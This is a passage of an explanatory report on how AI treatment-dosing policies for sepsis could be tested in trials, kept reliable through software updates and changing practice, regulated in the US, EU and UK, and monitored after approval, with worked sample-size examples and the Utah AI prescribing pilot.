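ARISE FLUIDS, a trial published in 2026, studied a similar question in emergency departments. NephJC's *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026) describes the question as what to do after a patient has received the first litre. A summary on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal reports that restricted fluid with early vasopressors did not increase the number of days patients were alive compared with more generous fluid. A clinician commenting there noted that several lesser outcomes favoured the restricted strategy, and wondered whether the trial had addressed the right question.

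These results don't support the idea that the AI Clinician would save lives merely by shifting treatment from fluid to vasopressors. They are somewhat reassuring about safety, because a moderate shift of that kind did not cause a large increase in deaths in CLOVERS. But neither trial tested the AI Clinician's doses. The trial strategies applied early in treatment, whereas its policy covers up to three days of intensive care. The death rate in CLOVERS was also well below the 22.5% in the records the AI Clinician learned from, so the CLOVERS patients were probably less sick. Any advantage of the AI Clinician would have to come from matching doses to patients, as with the OVISS rule.

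Matthew Semler, a Vanderbilt doctor quoted in the CLOVERS release, suggested that restoring blood pressure and circulation quickly may matter more than the method. If he is right, a policy that mainly chooses between fluid and vasopressors can do little to improve outcomes, however well it has learned from the records.

### Comparisons outside sepsis

Two treatment questions in one disease are too few to show how often records and trials agree. Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues reported a systematic comparison, RCT-DUPLICATE, in *JAMA* in 2023. They chose 32 randomised drug trials that seemed feasible to imitate and tried to reproduce each one with American insurance claims. They applied the trial's entry criteria to patients in the database, compared those who had started each drug, and adjusted for recorded differences between the groups.

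The correlation between the trial results and the database results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two agreed on statistical significance in 75% of cases. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers divided the trials this way after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the difference. Even so, observational estimates can be accurate when the question and the data are suitable.

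In 2024, Heyard and colleagues found that three design differences explained most of the disagreements. In some trials, treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims seldom record individual drugs. Others required patients to stop an existing medicine when they joined, which is rare in ordinary care. In a third group, the drug took a long time to work, and patients outside trials often stop taking such drugs too soon.

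Intensive-care databases record infusions hour by hour, so they avoid the problem with hospital drugs. But most of the imitated trials compared two treatments a doctor might choose between at one visit, often for fairly stable patients. A sepsis policy makes repeated decisions for patients whose condition changes quickly. The project's good results therefore support careful studies of single decisions more than evaluations of long dosing policies. OVISS falls between the two, because it concerns only one drug but repeats the decision every hour.

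### Testing the rule itself

Researchers could learn more about the OVISS rule without enrolling more patients by using data from VASSPR, which Peltan and colleagues say others may request in de-identified form once the results are out. For each patient, analysts could run the rule at the moment noradrenaline reached 0.1, before the early and late strategies diverged, and record whether it recommended starting vasopressin or waiting. They could then compare the two strategies within each group. If the rule correctly identifies who needs early treatment, the early strategy should have prevented deaths among patients for whom the rule recommended starting, and helped less or done harm among the rest.

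The hospital and month determined each patient's strategy, so doctors' choices would not confound this comparison. It could still miss a modest effect, since each group would contain only some of the patients. It would also test the rule's advice at only one moment, and patients advised to wait might have done best with a start somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. But a clear failure would be a good reason not to run a larger trial.

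A direct trial would compare a frozen version of the rule with a fixed threshold, perhaps 0.25, and with usual care. The fixed threshold matters because a comparison with usual care alone could not separate the benefit of choosing the right moment for each patient from the effect of using more vasopressin. Hospitals could alternate between the strategies, as they did in VASSPR, and the system would record each recommendation and the hour the doctor acted on it. The main outcome should be death from any cause, not the reward the algorithm learned to maximise. Cardiogenic shock would need close monitoring.

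A hospital group could realistically run such a trial if the OVISS estimate is about right. Detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35% with 80% power would take about 1,500 patients per group, before allowing for clustering and for advice that doctors ignore. A fall to 37% would still be worthwhile, but detecting it would take about 4,100 per group. A smaller experiment could first test whether doctors follow advice on when to start vasopressin. Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, a copy of a trial registration, describes a 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that uses decision-support software to randomise when patients get the drug.

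VASSPR also makes a trial of the OVISS rule easier to justify to an ethics committee. VASSPR's own committee waived individual consent partly because both thresholds were within the range of normal practice and doctors could override them. If doctors had always followed the 0.1 threshold, about 70% of the patients that VASSPR's planners expected would have received vasopressin, and deaths did not increase significantly at the hospitals that recommended this threshold. Under the OVISS rule, 87% of patients would receive the drug, which looks extreme beside the 31% who received it from their doctors but less so beside VASSPR's 70%.

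## Does the evidence last once the policy or the practice changes?

VASSPR took more than two and a half years from its first patient to its published result, and a trial of the OVISS rule could take as long. By the time the trial ended, the developers might have retrained the rule on newer patients, and doctors might treat septic shock differently. If hospitals had already adopted the rule, it would also have changed which patients received vasopressin, and therefore what the newer records contain.

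### A new version of the policy

Retraining can change a policy's advice even when the developers don't intend it to. Lu and colleagues got quite different vasopressor doses just by changing the random starting values. A trial result therefore applies to the version of the policy used in the trial.

A developer can use held-out records to check whether an updated alarm forecasts better, but not whether a policy's new doses are safe. To assess the doses, the developer has to rely on an off-policy estimate or treat new patients. Suppose 30% of patients die under the old version, and the developer wants to show that the new one raises mortality by no more than three percentage points. A trial with the usual 80% power would need about 3,700 patients on each version. Few developers could run a trial that large for every update.

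If a developer accepts any update that raises mortality by no more than one percentage point over the previous version, five updates could each pass and together raise mortality by five points. Comparing every update with the original version prevents this.

Some developers may want to tune a policy to each hospital, which leaves less evidence about each version. If 20 hospitals treat 10,000 patients a year in total and each uses its own version, each version treats an average of only 500 patients a year. With 500 patients, the 95% margin of error on a 30% death rate is about four percentage points either way.

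### A change in medical practice

A policy can become outdated even if its software never changes. The AI Clinician's training records end in 2012, and new trials have since changed how doctors treat sepsis. A future drug might not be among the policy's 25 actions.

Suppose a trial finds that 30% of patients die under usual care and 27% with an adviser. Five years later, a new treatment has reduced deaths under usual care to 24%. The adviser's doses don't suit patients on the new treatment, and 25% of patients die in hospitals that use the adviser. It now causes one extra death in every 100 patients, but those hospitals would see mortality fall from 27% to 25% and might credit the adviser. They could discover the harm only by comparing their patients with similar patients treated without the adviser over the same period.

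Zhao recommends testing policies on data from later years as well as from other hospitals, because randomly splitting the records puts the same mix of old and new practice in the training and test sets. For example, a developer could train a policy on patients from 2015 to 2020 and evaluate it on patients from 2021 to 2024. This shows how well the policy would have performed after past changes, but future changes may differ. Some methods search for a policy that performs acceptably under a range of possible changes. Zhao warns that their guarantees are falsely reassuring if the range leaves out the change that happens.

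### How following the advice removes the evidence

An adviser becomes harder to evaluate once doctors follow it, because fewer patients get the treatment it doesn't recommend. Suppose 1,000 patients a year reach a certain state, and without the adviser, doctors give 400 of them a low dose of vasopressor and 600 a high dose. If the adviser recommends the low dose and doctors follow it 95% of the time, choosing in the old proportions for the rest, 970 patients now get the low dose and only 30 get the high one.

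Three years later, the developers want to know whether the high dose would be better after all. The old records included 600 patients on the high dose, so a 30% death rate had a 95% margin of error of under four percentage points. A year of new records includes only 30 such patients, which widens the margin to about 16 points. If doctors always followed the advice, the new records would include no patients on the high dose, and no statistical method could estimate how patients would do on it without outside assumptions.

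The problem is worse for a series of decisions. If a new version disagrees with the old one at three of 18 decisions, and doctors' choices follow the percentages above at each, only about two patients in 100,000 would have received the whole course that the new version recommends. Such high adherence is realistic. In the iNCDSS insulin trial, doctors departed from only eight recommendations, so the trial provided almost no evidence about alternatives.

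The few patients who still get a dose the policy doesn't recommend are also likely to be unusual. Suppose the high dose is better, but doctors now give it only to patients who are deteriorating fast. Half of these patients die, compared with 30% of those on the low dose. Retraining the policy on these records would push it further toward the low dose. This is similar to a self-fulfilling forecast, and it can happen even if the original policy was trained on good data.

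Doctors' habits may change too. New doctors who train alongside the adviser may come to regard the low dose as normal and choose it even when the system is switched off, so a hospital that withdraws an adviser can't assume that care will return to what it was. Zhao notes that users may also learn to anticipate a system, and that its recommendations may alter what they write in the record.

### American rules on decision support

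In the United States, the rules for a treatment adviser depend first on whether it counts as a medical device. Federal law excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from that category. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of guidance that the FDA finalised in January 2026, lists four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

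In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because a doctor is unlikely to have time for such a review. It therefore counts a sepsis alarm as a device. It doesn't count software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood tests to suggest several options for intravenous fluid, provided doctors can review the basis for the suggestions. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't said which decisions are time-critical.

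A sepsis adviser like the AI Clinician would very probably need FDA authorisation, even though a doctor might have time to review a dose that changes every four hours. The AI Clinician uses repeated vital signs, and the FDA counts software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a device. The FDA says it won't enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That exception hardly fits sepsis dosing, because doctors disagree about the right dose.

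The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the algorithm works, which data it relies on, how well it did in clinical studies, and what information is missing for the patient, so that doctors can review the basis for its advice. This works well for a program that applies a guideline, because the doctor can check the patient against it. But when a system learns which dose to recommend, it relies on a comparison among thousands of past patients. Even with a good explanation, a doctor at the bedside can't check whether those who got the recommended dose were as sick as her own patient.

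The rules for more autonomous systems are less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Both criteria would also suit treatment policies, although the FDA's discussion paper sets no binding rules and many treatment policies don't use generative AI. *GenAI*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, reports more than 500 comments. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is also among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

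### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA authorise specified changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The agency issued the current version of the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

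In one hypothetical example in the guidance, a manufacturer retrains an alarm to reduce false alarms. The new version's sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's, which prevents small losses from adding up over several updates. Another example is closer to a treatment policy. A manufacturer takes software that recommends ventilator settings and retrains it for patients with a particular condition at particular sites. The manufacturer must then check the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, using limits fixed beforehand. If the manufacturer can't follow the planned test, it needs a new review.

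Checking outcomes is the right test for a policy. But the ventilator example gives no sample size, and a plan that allowed outcomes to be checked in just 50 patients would offer little protection. A plan for a sepsis policy should state how many patients will receive the new doses before general release and what will happen if the result is inconclusive.

Some authorised devices adapt to the patient without a new review. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, an insulin-dosing system that the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from the wearer's body weight and adjusts its dosing as glucose readings arrive. The method of adjustment is fixed, and researchers tested it in a randomised trial of 326 people before clearance. The evidence therefore covers the adaptation as well as the starting doses.

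A system that learned from one group of patients how to treat the next would be much harder to cover in advance. The FDA includes such "continuous learning" in the scope of its guidance and says it "will consider" plans for automatic updates. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. But the guidance names no authorised device that works this way, and its examples are all hypothetical. There is no clear public evidence that the FDA has authorised any treatment device that learns like this.

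### Rules in Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software in its highest risk class if it informs treatment decisions that could cause death. An independent body must assess such a device before sale and approve later changes that could affect its safety. These rules would probably cover a sepsis dosing adviser.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Developers of systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. As in the United States, planned changes that were assessed at the start don't trigger a fresh assessment. As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act set their start date for August 2027, and the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

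The United Kingdom's device rules date back to 2002. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale. In 2023, the UK regulator, the MHRA, agreed on principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* shows that British and American officials were still working on frameworks for generative AI in October 2026. An international forum of regulators has posted guidance on change control plans to bring national rules closer together, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

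### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators can also reduce oversight in stages as experience grows. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

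ASCO AI in Oncology doesn't describe the system as reinforcement learning. The system chooses among preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't treat severe acne. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in the article, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review, since a state can waive only its own rules.

Reviewing this many patients can rule out only fairly common harms. If physicians find no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3%. If they find none among 500, it is 0.6%. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 patients would have a 61% chance of not appearing among those 500. This may be acceptable for acne creams, because serious reactions are rare and a patient can stop using the cream. An earlier Utah pilot, which renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, requires more review. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps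 into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no harm among those 1,000, the upper limit would be 0.3%.

A physician who checks a sample of prescriptions each week will be slow to find rare errors. If one prescription in 200 is wrong and the physician checks 20 a week, finding the first error will take about ten weeks on average. By then, a system that issues 1,000 prescriptions a week would have made about 50 errors.

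Nolla says clinicians reviewing its prescription recommendations agreed with more than 96% of them, but agreement doesn't show whether the patients got better or had a reaction. If the company changed the software after 300 patients, those patients' results would be weaker evidence about the new version. A staged plan should specify which updates send the system back to an earlier stage.

The same numbers would be far too small for a sepsis adviser. If 30% of patients normally die, 15 extra deaths among 500 could easily be due to chance.

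### What to monitor

Hospitals that use a prediction model monitor its inputs, its accuracy and patient outcomes. A treatment policy needs further checks, because it can become dangerous even when the data feed is working correctly. Zhao recommends tracking how often the policy chooses each action and how often clinicians override it, along with outcomes, uncertainty and results in patient subgroups. The triggers in this table are examples, and a hospital would have to choose its own before launch.

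| What to track | What a change could mean | Possible trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each dose, recommended and given | An update or a new data format has altered the advice | The share of patients advised to have the highest dose doubles |
| Overrides, by patient group | More overrides may mean worse advice, and very few may mean that doctors have stopped checking | The rate doubles, or falls close to zero |
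| Overlap | Too few patients get another dose for a later evaluation | Fewer than 50 patients a year in a common state get any other dose |
| Deaths and complications, by software version | The policy, the patients or other treatment has changed | Mortality exceeds a limit set in advance |

Overrides give quick warnings. If doctors normally reject 10% of recommendations, a rise to 20% would stand out within about 200 recommendations. Mortality takes much longer to reveal a problem. A hospital group that treats 50 patients a week and measures survival after 90 days would treat about 640 patients with a faulty update before the first of them reached day 90. The group therefore needs to track early signs, such as dangerously low blood pressure, as well as 90-day survival.

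In its change control guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will track adverse events for different updates and whether they have a plan to return to an earlier version. Going back is more complicated for a policy than for an alarm, because a patient halfway through treatment may be in a condition that the new version's doses produced and that was rare in the earlier version's data. The plan should therefore specify who takes over dosing for patients already being treated.

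### Randomising after approval

Monitoring can show that more patients are dying but not whether the adviser is the cause. One remedy is to keep randomising on a small scale after approval. A hospital group could switch off the adviser for a randomly chosen 10% of patients, or for randomly chosen months at each hospital. It would then have a comparison group treated without the adviser under current medical practice, and it would know the probability of each assignment.

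Suppose the group treats 10,000 patients a year, about 30% of whom die. If 1,000 of them are individually randomised each year to care without the adviser and 9,000 to care with it, the 95% margin of error on the difference in mortality is about three percentage points after one year. After four years it is about 1.5 points, provided the adviser's effect stays the same.

The objection to randomising is that some patients would lose a treatment that a trial has already shown to work. If the adviser still prevents three deaths in every 100 patients, withholding it from 1,000 patients a year leads to about 30 more deaths. Many ethics committees would refuse, and many patients would not consent. But if changes in practice mean the adviser now causes three extra deaths in every 100 patients, it is causing 270 deaths a year among the other 9,000, and without a comparison group the hospitals may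 never find out. The case for randomising is therefore weak just after a convincing trial and grows stronger as the software and medical practice change.

An update lets the group test the adviser without withdrawing it from any patient. When a new version is ready, the group can choose at random which hospitals receive it first and compare them with those still using the old one. The hospitals would have to introduce the update in some order anyway. This comparison can't show whether both versions have become worse than usual care, so an occasional comparison with usual care would still be valuable after a major change in treatment.

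To preserve evidence about individual doses, the system could sometimes recommend its second choice at random. Because this is exploration, in intensive care it should be limited to doses that doctors consider equally reasonable for that patient, and doctors should be free to refuse. If 100 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example received the high dose this way each year, the margin of error on their death rate would be nine percentage points after one year and four after five. The evidence would build slowly, but doctors would not have selected those patients for being unusually ill. VASSPR's ethics committee accepted a similar arrangement.
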